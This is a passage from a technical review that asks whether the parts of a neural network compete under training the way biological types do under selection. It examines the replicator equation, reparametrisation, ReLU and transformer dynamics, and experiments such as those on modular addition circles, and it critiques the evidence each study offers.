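The first path always grows at twice the rate of the second, so the second path's growth factor is the square root of the first's. Over the whole run, the first grows about 95-fold and the second about tenfold. Both fitnesses fall to zero when the error does, so both paths stop growing, and the slower one does not shrink.

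Wang, Ghosal and Mazumder (2023), in *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks*, give the general solution for networks of this kind. If the accumulated error settles to a limit, gradient flow ends at the effective weights that fit the data and minimise

$$\sum_i \Bigl(w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{w_i(0)} - w_i\Bigr),$$

where $w_i(0)$ is the starting value. The starting sizes therefore have a permanent effect. If both paths in the example start at 0.0001, they end at about 0.995 and 0.010, because a longer period of growth gives the faster path a larger lead. Wang and colleagues use this dependence to solve cost-minimisation problems: they start the more expensive options at smaller sizes, and training then favours the cheap ones.

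### What it takes to eliminate a part

Both paths in the example survive, although biologists often expect the less fit of two competitors to die out. They survive because the difference in their fitness, $2e$, lasts only as long as the error does. One path can eliminate another only if a difference in their fitness persists.

Weight decay can do this. Suppose that each $u_i$ also decays at rate $\lambda$, which takes $2\lambda$ from the growth rate of each $w_i$. The same subtraction from every fitness has no direct effect on the shares. It does, however, stop the error from reaching zero. The first path comes to rest when $4e = 2\lambda$, or $e = \lambda/2$. At that point the second path's growth rate is

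$$2e - 2\lambda = -\lambda ,$$

so it shrinks at rate $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the network nearly fits the target within two units of time, but the second path then needs about 46 more to lose 99% of its size. Someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would still find both paths.

A cap on the total can have the same effect. If the training rule holds $w_1 + w_2$ at 0.5, the prediction can't exceed 0.5, so the error stays at or above 0.5. The ratio of the second path to the first then falls by a factor of at least 2.7 per unit of time. A cap loose enough for the network to fit the target would not eliminate the second path.

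The third possibility is that a path becomes harmful. In the earlier example of parts A and B, A shrinks because the growth of B makes the two overshoot together on the first training example. If each part is a squared weight, B must start slightly above zero, since a squared weight of exactly zero cannot grow. A also shrinks much more slowly than before, because its growth rate is proportional to the overshoot, which shrinks along with A. After 50 units of time, A still has a size of about 0.01.

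Two paths with identical effects have identical slopes, so the ratio between the paths stays constant, whether or not both decay at the same rate. Duplicate parts in such a network are like neutral gene variants in an infinite population. Multiplicative growth alone therefore does not imply that one part will replace the other, even when one is redundant.

### Which parametrisations give which growth laws

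Squaring is only one way to build an effective weight $w$ from a single parameter $u$. In general, gradient flow on $u$ moves $w$ at the rate $-(dw/du)^2 g$, so the growth law depends on which function of $u$ the designer chose.

| Effective weight | $(dw/du)^2$ | Growth of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | Independent of size |
| $u^2/4$ | $w$ | Proportional to size |
| $e^u$ | $w^2$ | Proportional to size squared |
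| $\tfrac12(1+\sin u)$ | $w(1-w)$ | Replicator equation for two types |

*Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) gives these examples and proves a general theorem about them. In mirror descent, each choice of divergence has its own factor in place of $(dw/du)^2$. If the two factors agree everywhere, gradient flow on $u$ and the continuous form of mirror descent on $w$ follow the same path. For several weights, the factor becomes a matrix describing how each parameter affects every effective weight. Amid and Warmuth credit the squared case, which was already known, to Ethan Akin, who worked on the geometry of population genetics in the 1970s.

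In the last row of the table, one free parameter controls two shares, $w$ and $1-w$. Ordinary gradient flow on that parameter gives the exact replicator equation, whereas the usual softmax scores give the slower rate with an extra factor of $w(1-w)$. For more than two squared weights, Amid and Warmuth add a projection, which standard training lacks, to keep the total at one.

Their theorem requires someone to propose a divergence and check it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a condition that depends only on how the effective weights are built from the parameters. One effective weight can be pushed up for a fixed time by moving the parameters along its gradient, and then a second can be pushed up in the same way. The parametrisation is *commuting* if reversing the order of the two pushes leaves the parameters in the same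 final position. Li and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, gradient flow with a commuting parametrisation is equivalent to continuous-time mirror descent on the effective weights, whatever the loss.

This is because only the total push on each effective weight then matters, not the order of the pushes. In the example above, $w_1$ at any moment is 0.01 times the exponential of the total push so far. Bayes' rule has the same property.

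The condition holds automatically if each effective weight has its own parameters, but it can fail if effective weights share a parameter. For example, suppose the parameters $(u_1, u_2)$ start at $(1, 1)$ and the effective weights are $u_1^2$ and $u_1u_2$. Moving along the gradient of $u_1^2$ until $u_1$ doubles, and then along the gradient of $u_1u_2$ for a time of $\ln 2$, takes the parameters to $(3.25, 2.75)$. Making the same two moves in the opposite order takes them to $(4, 2)$.

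In an ordinary fully connected layer, every weight lies on many paths, so the paths share parameters. Li and colleagues show that when the effective weights are the entries of a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, no form of mirror descent reproduces gradient flow for some starting points and losses that change during training. Conversely, they prove that every continuous mirror descent rule corresponds to gradient flow in some set of parameters. An engineer could therefore build a model whose parts follow a chosen selection-like rule, but whether an existing network does so depends on its architecture.

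### Other architectures and optimisers

The example with two coefficients shows roughly how much these conditions matter in practice. In each row of the table below, both coefficients start at 0.01, and training continues until the prediction, which is the first coefficient plus half the second, reaches 1.

| Construction and training rule | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters, gradient flow | 0.80 | 0.40 |
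| Squared parameters, gradient flow | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Fully connected linear network with two layers, gradient flow | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Squared parameters, sign descent | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The third row follows from a formula in Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*. Their network multiplies the inputs by a matrix of weights and the result by a list of weights, without any other operation in between. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs with a list of coefficients $\beta$. If the two layers start in balance, the coefficients follow

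$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\Bigl(\|\beta\|\,g + \frac{\beta\cdot g}{\|\beta\|}\,\beta\Bigr),$$

where $g$ is the list of slopes and $\|\beta\|$ is the length of $\beta$. The first term depends on the size of the whole list and not on the size of each coefficient, so even a coefficient of zero grows if its slope favours it. That is why the result is so close to the first row. A small coefficient in this network has no handicap of the kind that a rare type has in a population.

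No form of mirror descent matches this equation as it stands, but one does if the clock runs at a speed proportional to the square root of $\|\beta\|$. Vega and colleagues credit this technique to earlier work and prove that, for convex losses, the process continues for all time and converges, provided the loss starts below its value at $\beta = 0$. Changing the clock alters only how fast the network moves along its path. The divergence is still not the one behind the replicator equation, so although the network follows a mirror descent rule, its coefficients do not behave like a population. Vega and colleagues obtain similar results for weight normalisation, a technique that trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately.

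Requiring the effective weights to follow mirror descent is stricter than requiring equations that involve only those weights. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) looks for weaker conditions under which the effective weights determine their own later values, and leaves variable-clock versions for practical deep architectures to future research.

The last row of the table uses *sign descent*, an optimiser that moves each parameter up or down by the same amount, however steep the slope is. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) uses it as a simple stand-in for Adam. In the example, both slopes have the same sign, so both parameters rise at the same speed and the two coefficients remain equal, although one is twice as useful as the other.

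Jacobs and colleagues also show how growth depends on depth. Let an effective weight $w$ be the product of $L$ equal weights. Under gradient flow, $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w^{2-2/L}$ times the slope, so for a given slope its growth is proportional to its size only when $L = 2$. In deeper products, larger weights grow proportionally faster, so a difference in starting size matters more. The next table compares two paths with identical effects whose weights start at 0.02 and 0.01 and must grow until they sum to 1.

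| Weights in each product | Larger path at the end | Smaller path at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With three or four weights in a row, one path comes to dominate an equally useful rival only because it started out larger. Someone who saw only the final sizes might conclude that the larger path was better at the task. Under sign descent the exponent is $1 - 1/L$, so growth becomes proportional to size only as the depth $L$ goes to infinity, and even then every helpful path grows at the same proportional rate.

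Proportional growth also requires the layers to be balanced. If the two weights on a path are $u$ and $v$, their product $uv$ changes at the rate $-(u^2 + v^2)\,g$. For weights of 0.1 and 0.1, $u^2+v^2$ is 0.02. For weights of 1 and 0.01 it is about 1, so a path of the same size grows fifty times as fast, and its speed hardly changes as it grows. A path with weights of 1 and 0 can even start growing from an effective weight of zero. Gradient flow preserves the difference $u^2 - v^2$, but Jacobs and colleagues show that weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Weight decay therefore moves an unbalanced network towards proportional growth, as well as helping to eliminate the weaker parts.

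The kind of decay also matters. Adam is usually paired with the decay used in the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step that bypasses Adam's rescaling. For products of two weights under sign descent, Jacobs and colleagues find that this decay acts like a penalty on $|w|^{3/2}$, whose pull towards zero weakens as $|w|$ shrinks. In their tests on a version of the image network ResNet-50 with products in place of its weights, AdamW pushed the weights strongly towards zero only when the products were long and the decay was strong. Exclusion by decay, as in the squared-weight example, may therefore be weaker in networks trained with AdamW.

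Their theory also predicts that gradient descent will be slow to leave the region near zero, because weights that grow in proportion to their size grow slowly there. When they retrained a smaller image network on new pictures with a small learning rate, ordinary gradient descent reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. But Adam's rescaling makes its steps larger when the slopes are small, and gradient descent reached 94% with a larger learning rate, so much of the gap may be due to step size. The curvature measured at the end of training supports the theory more directly, since gradient descent with the small learning rate was still in a region with more directions of downward curvature.

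Finally, gradient descent takes finite steps in practice. As part of a more general result in *Non-convex online learning via algorithmic equivalence*, Ghai, Lu and Hazan (2022) compare gradient descent on squared weights with multiplicative weights. After one step, the two rules differ by at most order $\eta^{3/2}$. Ghai and colleagues use this bound to show that gradient descent still does nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice. Their assumptions fail when a weight is close to zero, so they keep every weight above a small minimum. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a part that is about to vanish, which is the case that matters most for exclusion.

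With random minibatches, a path whose slope varies a lot grows less than one with a steady slope and the same average, because the factors $(1-2\eta g)^2$ multiply from step to step, as with strains in a changing environment. This fits with earlier research, cited by Vega and colleagues, which found that noisy training can favour solutions with few large weights more strongly than noiseless training does.

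### The neural race

In a fully connected linear network, patterns of coefficients can grow in proportion to their own size, although single coefficients do not. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, study such patterns in *gated deep linear networks*. These are linear networks with gates that switch parts of the network on or off for each input, which lets the network compute functions that no linear network can. Saxe and colleagues fix the gates in advance and train only the weights.

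Their method breaks the training data into *modes*. A mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength in the data is a single number, $S$. If the data for the different paths have compatible modes and the weights start in line with them, each mode develops independently. For a path with two balanced layers, the mode's strength $s$ in the network follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(S - sD),$$

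where $D$ measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern. This is logistic growth, which biologists use for a population with limited resources. Different modes do not compete. Two paths that carry the same mode to the same output do, because each reduces the error that drives the other's growth.

Saxe and colleagues apply the theory to a network with $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, which makes $M^2$ possible tasks. The network could give each task its own path through the middle, or it could send several tasks through a shared path. Let $P$ be the number of tasks that share a middle path, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the strengths of a mode in the outer and middle layers. Then, apart from a constant that sets the unit of time,

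$$\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_1B_2\,\bigl(S - B_1^2B_2D\bigr), \qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,\bigl(S - B_1^2B_2D\bigr).$$

A larger $P$ speeds up learning in both the outer and middle layers. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, a path shared by all 100 tasks learns ten times as fast in its outer layers and a hundred times as fast in the middle as an equally strong path for a single task. This is because every training example updates the shared path, while only one in a hundred updates the single-task path.

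If both kinds of path are present in one network, the shared path should remove most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown much. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race. The dedicated paths stay small for the same reason as $w_2$ in the first example, and nothing in the equations shrinks them afterwards. The race is not an exact case of the replicator equation, since the paths have three layers and grow faster than in proportion to their size. The equations compare networks that each use one degree of sharing, so the claim that the fastest arrangement wins when several coexist is an inference that rests on simulations.

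In those simulations, the network trained on only some of the possible input-output combinations. A network with shared paths should also handle the missing combinations, since it translates every kind of input into a common form. This happened reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. With fewer, sharing gives a smaller speed advantage.

Two experiments with real images gave similar results. Rotating the images created different kinds of input, and permuting the labels created different kinds of output, with 10,000 tasks for handwritten digits and 1,600 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Performance on unseen combinations again approached performance on familiar ones at about 40% coverage. Networks with large starting weights learned the training combinations equally well but failed on the others, because their initial random connections were already strong enough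 to solve the task without much change. The reported results are errors, not the sizes of individual paths, so they are only indirect evidence for the race between paths.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron, a common type, passes on its input when that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it acts as its own gate. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Make Haste Slowly* that every ReLU network therefore has the same outputs as some gated linear network throughout training. This equivalence alone explains little, because copying the gates requires knowing which neurons the ReLU network switches on. It becomes useful when a few simple gating patterns are enough to match the ReLU network.

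They tested this on a task that involves sorting four points into two classes. Separating them using only two of the coordinates requires a curved or bent boundary, but a third coordinate separates the classes by a distance of $2\Delta$, so a straight boundary works whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. One gated network used two paths and a straight boundary, and the other used four paths, one for each point. The ReLU network, with 128 hidden neurons, closely followed whichever gated network learned faster. The changeover came at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. For smaller gaps, the ReLU network adopted the more complicated solution even though a straight boundary would still have worked.

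In a second task, the network had to report objects' properties, some of which depended on a context signal. The best match had one path that was always on and others that were each on in two of the three contexts, with the paths correcting one another's errors. The parts that won the race were not the ones a person would probably choose, such as a separate part for each context, which makes it harder to decide in advance what to count as a competitor.

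For individual neurons, the closest result to population dynamics is from Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. They analyse a ReLU network with one hidden layer that learns a linear function from random inputs, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time and no weight decay. A neuron's size is the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight. If the starting weights are small enough, every neuron first turns towards one of two directions, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight. The neurons in each group then grow at nearly the same rate per unit of size, and the group's total $P$ follows the logistic rule

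$$P' \approx P + \frac{\tau}{\beta}\,P\,(\beta - P),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the target function and $\tau$ is a rescaled step size.

The neurons in a group therefore keep almost the same shares after the turning phase, and those shares depend on how each neuron started. Suppose two neurons in a group have incoming and outgoing weights of equal size, but one already points in the right direction while the other is at right angles to it. The first ends up about four times as large as the second. After that, neither displaces the other, just as duplicate paths keep their ratio in the squared-weight example. The theorem covers networks of two or more neurons, but it assumes very small starting weights and steps, and a target that two neurons could represent.

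*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes something more like exclusion. It considers training inputs that are all at right angles to one another, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero. The loss stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly, each time because one more neuron has grown from almost nothing to its full size. While a neuron is tiny, the logarithm of its size rises at a steady rate that depends on which of the examples not yet fitted by the network switch it on. Once the neuron reaches full size, the network fits all of those examples and the neuron stops changing.

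Suppose there are four examples, each with a target of 1. Neuron A responds to the first three and neuron B to the last two. In rescaled time, A grows at a rate of $\sqrt3/4$ and reaches full size at about 2.3. B has been growing at $\sqrt2/4$ and would have reached full size at 2.8, but A now fits one of B's two examples, so B slows to a rate of 1/4 and reaches full size at 3.0. If B had responded only to examples that A fitted, it would have stopped growing and stayed close to zero. B's fitness therefore depends on what the other neurons have already learned. This resembles competition for food more closely than anything else in this section, although A only slows or stops B's growth and does not reduce its size.

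Town and colleagues trained a network of six neurons on 64 examples, and the loss dropped at the times their theory predicts. They say a theory for general data is currently out of reach. The theory of deeper networks is also limited. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey of related methods, discusses results on how neurons first align and says that extending them to ReLU networks with more than two layers seems to be "widely open".

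### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also contain products of weights. An attention head compares words using two matrices, the query and key matrices, which affect the comparison only through their product. Jacobs and colleagues model this product as two lists of numbers multiplied entry by entry. Each effective weight then has its own pair of parameters, so the model satisfies the commuting condition of Li and colleagues by construction. Real query and key matrices are full matrices, and Li and colleagues give a product of this kind as an example of a parametrisation that does not commute.

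The choice of optimiser is a second obstacle. Adam largely cancels the differences in steepness that give a more useful path its higher fitness in the squared-weight example. A transformer also has many layers, and softmax functions inside its attention heads, and the theorems in this section cover neither. Parts of a transformer may still compete to reduce the same errors, but a claim that their shares follow the replicator equation would need evidence from measurements, such as competition equations fitted to training runs.

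## Population equations tested on trained networks

The reinforcement learning experiments described earlier measured the shares of different answers. Only a few studies have tracked the rise and fall of parts inside a single network. In most of them, researchers train a network in the usual way and look for rules that describe its parts, which can show whether ordinary training resembles selection. *Pruning as Evolution* cannot show this because it writes a selection equation into the training rule.

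### Circles in modular addition

Ding and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition. With a modulus of 59, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. The network stores each number as a list of 128 adjustable values, called its *embedding*, and passes the two lists through two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

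Networks usually solve this task by arranging the numbers around circles, which turns addition into rotation. At frequency $k$, the number $t$ sits at the angle $2\pi kt/59$. Frequencies $k$ and $59-k$ give the same circle, so there are 29 different circles. A random initial embedding contains all 29 weakly, but only three to five remain after training.

To measure the strength of each circle, Ding and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits the embedding into one component per frequency. With $E_t$ for the embedding of the number $t$,

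$$F_k = \sum_{t=0}^{58} e^{-2\pi i k t/59}\,E_t ,$$

and the *signal* of circle $k$ is the squared length of $F_k$. Circles are unusually good candidates for competing types, because mathematics fixes the list of them before training starts.

Circles with a stronger initial signal tend to survive. Ding and colleagues trained each of ten random embeddings 50 times, each time with new random weights in the rest of the network and a new split of the data. The correlation between a circle's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. They also changed initial signals directly. When they raised a circle's signal far above the average, the circle survived almost every time, and when they cut it far below the average, the circle rarely survived. Because they set these signals themselves, the results are good evidence that the initial signal affects survival.

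A circle's early growth also predicted survival. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and its change over the first few steps separated circles that survived from those that died with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting death for every circle is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the data contained similar numbers of surviving and dying circles, the classifier did little or no better than that.

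One result conflicts with the replicator equation, under which a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from an initial embedding and then trained the network. Some of the removed circles came back, and the network ended up with four.

The surviving circles also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle in a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. More circles survive in larger embeddings, and without weight decay all of them survive, although the network then fails on sums that were not in its training data.

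### What the fitted equations show

Ecologists often model interacting species with the Lotka-Volterra equations. Each species grows or shrinks in proportion to its own numbers, at a rate that depends on the numbers of the others. A change of variables turns these equations into a replicator equation with one extra type, so a good fit to the circles would have been relevant evidence.

Ding and colleagues first fitted a version that included the products of all pairs of signals. With 29 circles, this means 464 coefficients for each circle. The equation matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but when they used it to simulate a whole trajectory, small errors built up and the solution became unstable. They then dropped the products and fitted

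$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j + b_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the signal of circle $i$. This reproduced the first 1,000 steps well, even with a fitting method that sets most of the coefficients to zero. Ding and colleagues interpret some pairs of circles as collaborating and others as competing.

The linear equation does not describe selection. Under selection, every term in a type's growth is multiplied by the type's current size, so an absent type cannot grow. In the fitted equation, a circle with no signal can still grow through $b_i$ or through the signals of other circles. This is consistent with the return of the missing circles, but it is evidence against the replicator equation.

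A good fit does not show that the circles interact, either. Ding and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5, which together shrink every weight by 0.5% per step. A circle that received no gradient would lose more than 99.99% of its signal in 1,000 steps. The equation $dx_i/dt = -0.01\,x_i$, which has no terms for other circles, would describe this decline almost exactly. Most of the 29 circles die out, so much of the fit may come from weight decay.

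The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Suppose two circles both shrink by 1% per step, and circle 2 always has twice the signal of circle 1. Then $dx_1/dt = -0.01\,x_1$ and $dx_1/dt = -0.005\,x_2$ fit the data equally well, but in the second equation circle 2 appears to suppress circle 1. Telling them apart would require changing circle 2 and checking whether circle 1 responds. Ding and colleagues also fitted new coefficients to each run, so the fits do not show that coefficients from one run can predict another. They add that linear equations are not surprising here, because the training of very wide networks is close to linear.

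### Races without interaction

A later theory of the same task describes growth without interaction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study networks with one hidden layer. Their main experiment uses a modulus of 23, which allows 11 frequencies, and 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of all the frequencies and end up almost entirely at one frequency.

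For the theory, He and colleagues assume very small starting weights and neurons that square their input. Take one frequency in one neuron. Let $\alpha$ be its strength in the incoming weights, $\beta$ its strength in the outgoing weights, and $D$ the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. With $p$ for the modulus, the strengths early in training follow

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D ,$$

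while $D$ moves towards zero. No other frequency and no other neuron appears in these equations.

Once the waves line up and the two layers are in balance, a frequency's strength grows in proportion to its own square. Suppose two such frequencies start at 0.0010 and 0.0011. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, to 0.11, the weaker one has reached only 0.01. The weaker one's share of the total has fallen from 48% to 8%, even though it would have grown no faster without the stronger one.

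He et al. call this a competition. They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same strength, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably comes to dominate. The frequencies do not affect one another, at least while the weights are small. Weight decay later removes the losing ones. One could still write a replicator equation for the frequencies' shares by defining each frequency's fitness as its growth rate, but, as Baez pointed out, this works for any positive quantities.

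The result also depends on whether the types are measured in single neurons or across the network. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron keeps only one of its 11 frequencies, but the network keeps all 11 because different neurons keep different ones. Ding and colleagues measured signals across the whole embedding, where most circles disappear entirely. The theory of races inside neurons does not explain those losses.

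### Competition caused by the optimiser

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task should have taken about ten times as long to learn, but took only about twice as long. The network began to improve rapidly on the rare task just as it finished learning the common one.

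Liu and colleagues trace this pattern to the way some optimisers rescale gradients. Under sign descent, the simple stand-in for Adam, only the direction of each slope matters. While the common task has much steeper slopes, it determines nearly all the directions, and the rare task has little influence until the common one is almost finished. In their *resource model*, $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has not yet learned, $p_i$ is how often the skill occurs, and

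$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $N_0$ represents wasted effort. They tuned $N_0$ until the equation matched simulations of a simplified network in which each skill is one direction among the parameters.

Each $u_i$ shrinks in proportion to itself, so the replicator equation applies here, with fitness equal to $-\eta p_i$ divided by the denominator. But the types are the errors that remain on each skill, not parts of the network. The error on the rarest skill is the "fittest" because it shrinks most slowly.

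The denominator is the same for every skill, so it changes the speed of learning but not the path. In the simplified network, plain gradient descent follows the same path without interference between skills. The table gives the time to learn 99% of each skill when the skills' frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1 and no effort is wasted. The two rows use different units of time.

| Rule | Common skill | Rare skill | Rare skill with the common one removed |
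|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 5.1 | 46 | 46 |
| Resource model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Under both rules, the network has learned 40% of the rare skill by the time it has learned 99% of the common one. A graph of one skill against the other would therefore look the same with or without competition. The rules differ in the last column, where removing the common skill halves the rare skill's learning time only if the skills compete. Ding and colleagues also used an optimiser related to Adam, which might account for part of any interaction between their circles.

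### Strategies that share parts

Two solutions inside a network may also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each example shows two labelled characters, then a third from the same class as one of them. The network can copy the matching character's label, or recall the label that class always had in training and choose it from the two shown.

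To see which strategy prevails, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels so that copying and recall gave different answers. Copying appeared early in training and then gave way to recall. Although this looks like one type replacing another in the network's behaviour, the second layer hardly changed, because both strategies use it. The change was in the first layer, where attention heads that had attended to the previous item began to attend to the current one.

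The two strategies also help each other. On data that only copying can solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had ended up using recall. Treating the strategies as separate populations would mean counting their shared second layer twice.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of copying in a small mathematical model trained by gradient descent. In the model, copying and recall share two components and each has one of its own, with a penalty that discourages keeping both unshared components. According to the model, copying should last if it eventually becomes as accurate as recall. To test this, they trained new networks on examples in which the matching character was the identical drawing, not another drawing from the same class. Copying then persisted, and it showed no sign of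 fading in a 12-layer transformer either.

This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, because the model led to a prediction about new runs. But the prediction was about which strategy would last, not how fast its share would change. The competition in the model comes from a penalty that Singh and colleagues added, and the model's components follow the gradient of a single loss rather than the replicator equation.

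### Features that appear and disappear in language models

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for features that persisted during training in two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. At seven points in training, they used sparse autoencoders to split each model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to certain pieces of text. They matched features from one point to the next by comparing when each was active.

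Features that were active across a wide range of text early in training were much more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The measurement may explain part of this gap, because Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of the sampled text. A feature active on 0.6% of the text therefore needs a much smaller drop than a broad one to count as dead.

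Stecher and colleagues also used activity at step 1,000 to predict which features would belong to a group of about 50 long-lasting ones. Given one member of the group and one other feature, the predictor ranked the member higher about four times out of five. In the smaller model, four of its top 37 guesses were members, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They tested the predictor on features it had not seen, but these came from the same model. They refer to selection, but they do not fit a growth equation and they describe their evidence as correlational.

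### Selection written into the training rule

Shah and Khan took the constructive approach. They gave each neuron in the hidden layers a *mass*, $m_i$, which starts at 1 and multiplies the neuron's weights. Gradient descent trains the weights, while the masses follow the replicator equation with fitness

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\right| - \lambda m_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ is small. After training, they removed the neurons with the lowest masses. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 768 removable neurons. One version of the rule added mutation.

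| Neurons removed | Accuracy, replicator rule | Accuracy, with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 35% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 45% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The only baseline is the network before pruning. Shah and Khan did not test removing neurons at random or by the size of their weights, so the results do not show that the masses identify unimportant neurons better than simpler methods. They ran each version once, so the small differences between the columns are hard to interpret. A third version, "normalised growth", gave the same results as the replicator rule because it is the same equation in different notation.

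Shah and Khan describe pruning as the extinction of populations, but no neuron came close to extinction. They capped the selection signal at 0.10 and used a step size of 0.0005. If the cap applied to the gap between a neuron's fitness and the average, a mass could shrink by at most 0.005% per step, or from 1 to 0.626 over the 9,380 steps of training. The reported masses fit this calculation. None was below 0.6, and 35% were below about 0.631, which means those neurons shrank at almost the maximum rate throughout. Even at the maximum rate, reaching a mass of 0.01 would have taken about ten times as many steps.

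The absolute value in the fitness formula causes another problem. Suppose that raising the mass of neuron A increases the loss at a rate of 0.5, and raising the mass of neuron B reduces it at a rate of 0.1. Both masses are 1. Ignoring the small $\lambda$ term, the fitnesses are 0.5 and 0.1, so A grows at a rate of 0.2, B shrinks at the same rate, and these changes raise the loss at a rate of 0.12. A harmful neuron can grow because the absolute value removes the sign of the loss's slope. Ordinary gradient descent on the masses would shrink A and enlarge B.

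A neuron's mass is not a reliable measure of its influence, either. Only the product of mass and weights affects the output, so if the mass falls to 0.65, gradient descent can cancel the change by making the weights about 1.5 times as large.

Shah and Khan's experiment could show that selection is a useful way to prune, but even a perfect result would not show that ordinary training follows the replicator equation. They chose that equation to govern the masses, so the masses would follow it whatever the neurons did, and an ordinary network has neither these masses nor a rule that governs them.

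### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would start by fixing the list of parts and the measure of their size before training. The choice of measure matters. If a part's size grows at a speed that does not depend on its size, its squared size grows faster when it is larger, and someone who recorded only the squares might see a weak form of selection. Fitness also needs a measurement of its own, separate from growth. One candidate is $r_i$, the amount by which the loss falls per unit of added size. The replicator equation then predicts that the shares of any two parts change according to

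$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = c\,(r_i - r_j),$$

with the same constant $c$ for every pair.

The researchers would estimate $c$ from some training runs and use the same value to predict the shares in other runs with new random starting weights. They would compare the prediction errors with those of simpler rules, including one in which each part grows independently and one that predicts that every part dies.

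They would also change a part's starting size and measure its growth before the change alters the rest of the network. Three growth laws give different predictions when the slope of the loss stays the same.

| Growth law | Double the starting size | Start at zero | Ratio of two parts with equal slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of size | Growth unchanged | Part grows | Moves towards 1 |
| Proportional to size | Growth doubles | Part stays at zero | Stays constant |
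| Proportional to size squared | Growth quadruples | Part stays at zero | Moves away from 1 |

Only the middle row agrees with the replicator equation when fitness is the benefit per unit of size. Removing one competing part would separately test whether the parts interact. If the remaining parts grow exactly as before, they were growing independently. Repeating the test with plain gradient descent would show how much of any interaction comes from the optimiser.

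Modular addition is a good place to start testing how growth depends on size. Ding and colleagues changed the starting sizes of circles, but they recorded which circles survived, not how growth depended on size. The return of missing circles already rules out an exact replicator equation for embedding signals, though the equation might still hold approximately for circles that start well above zero. The test would also need a manageable amount of computing, since all their experiments took about 45 days on a single graphics processor. For a language model, researchers would first need a list of parts obtained independently of the run they want to predict.

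## Arguments that carry evolutionary conclusions over to network parts

A biological conclusion can hold for network parts that do not follow the replicator equation exactly, as long as they meet the conditions from which biologists derived it. Some writers think the circuits in trained networks come close enough to meeting those conditions.

### The case for transfer

Erden gives the simplest version. An untrained network contains a far greater variety of random weight patterns than its task needs. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others, until a stable set of useful patterns remains. Erden uses this reading to explain why networks forget. When a network that has learned one task trains on another, the new loss changes weights throughout the network, including those the old task relied on.

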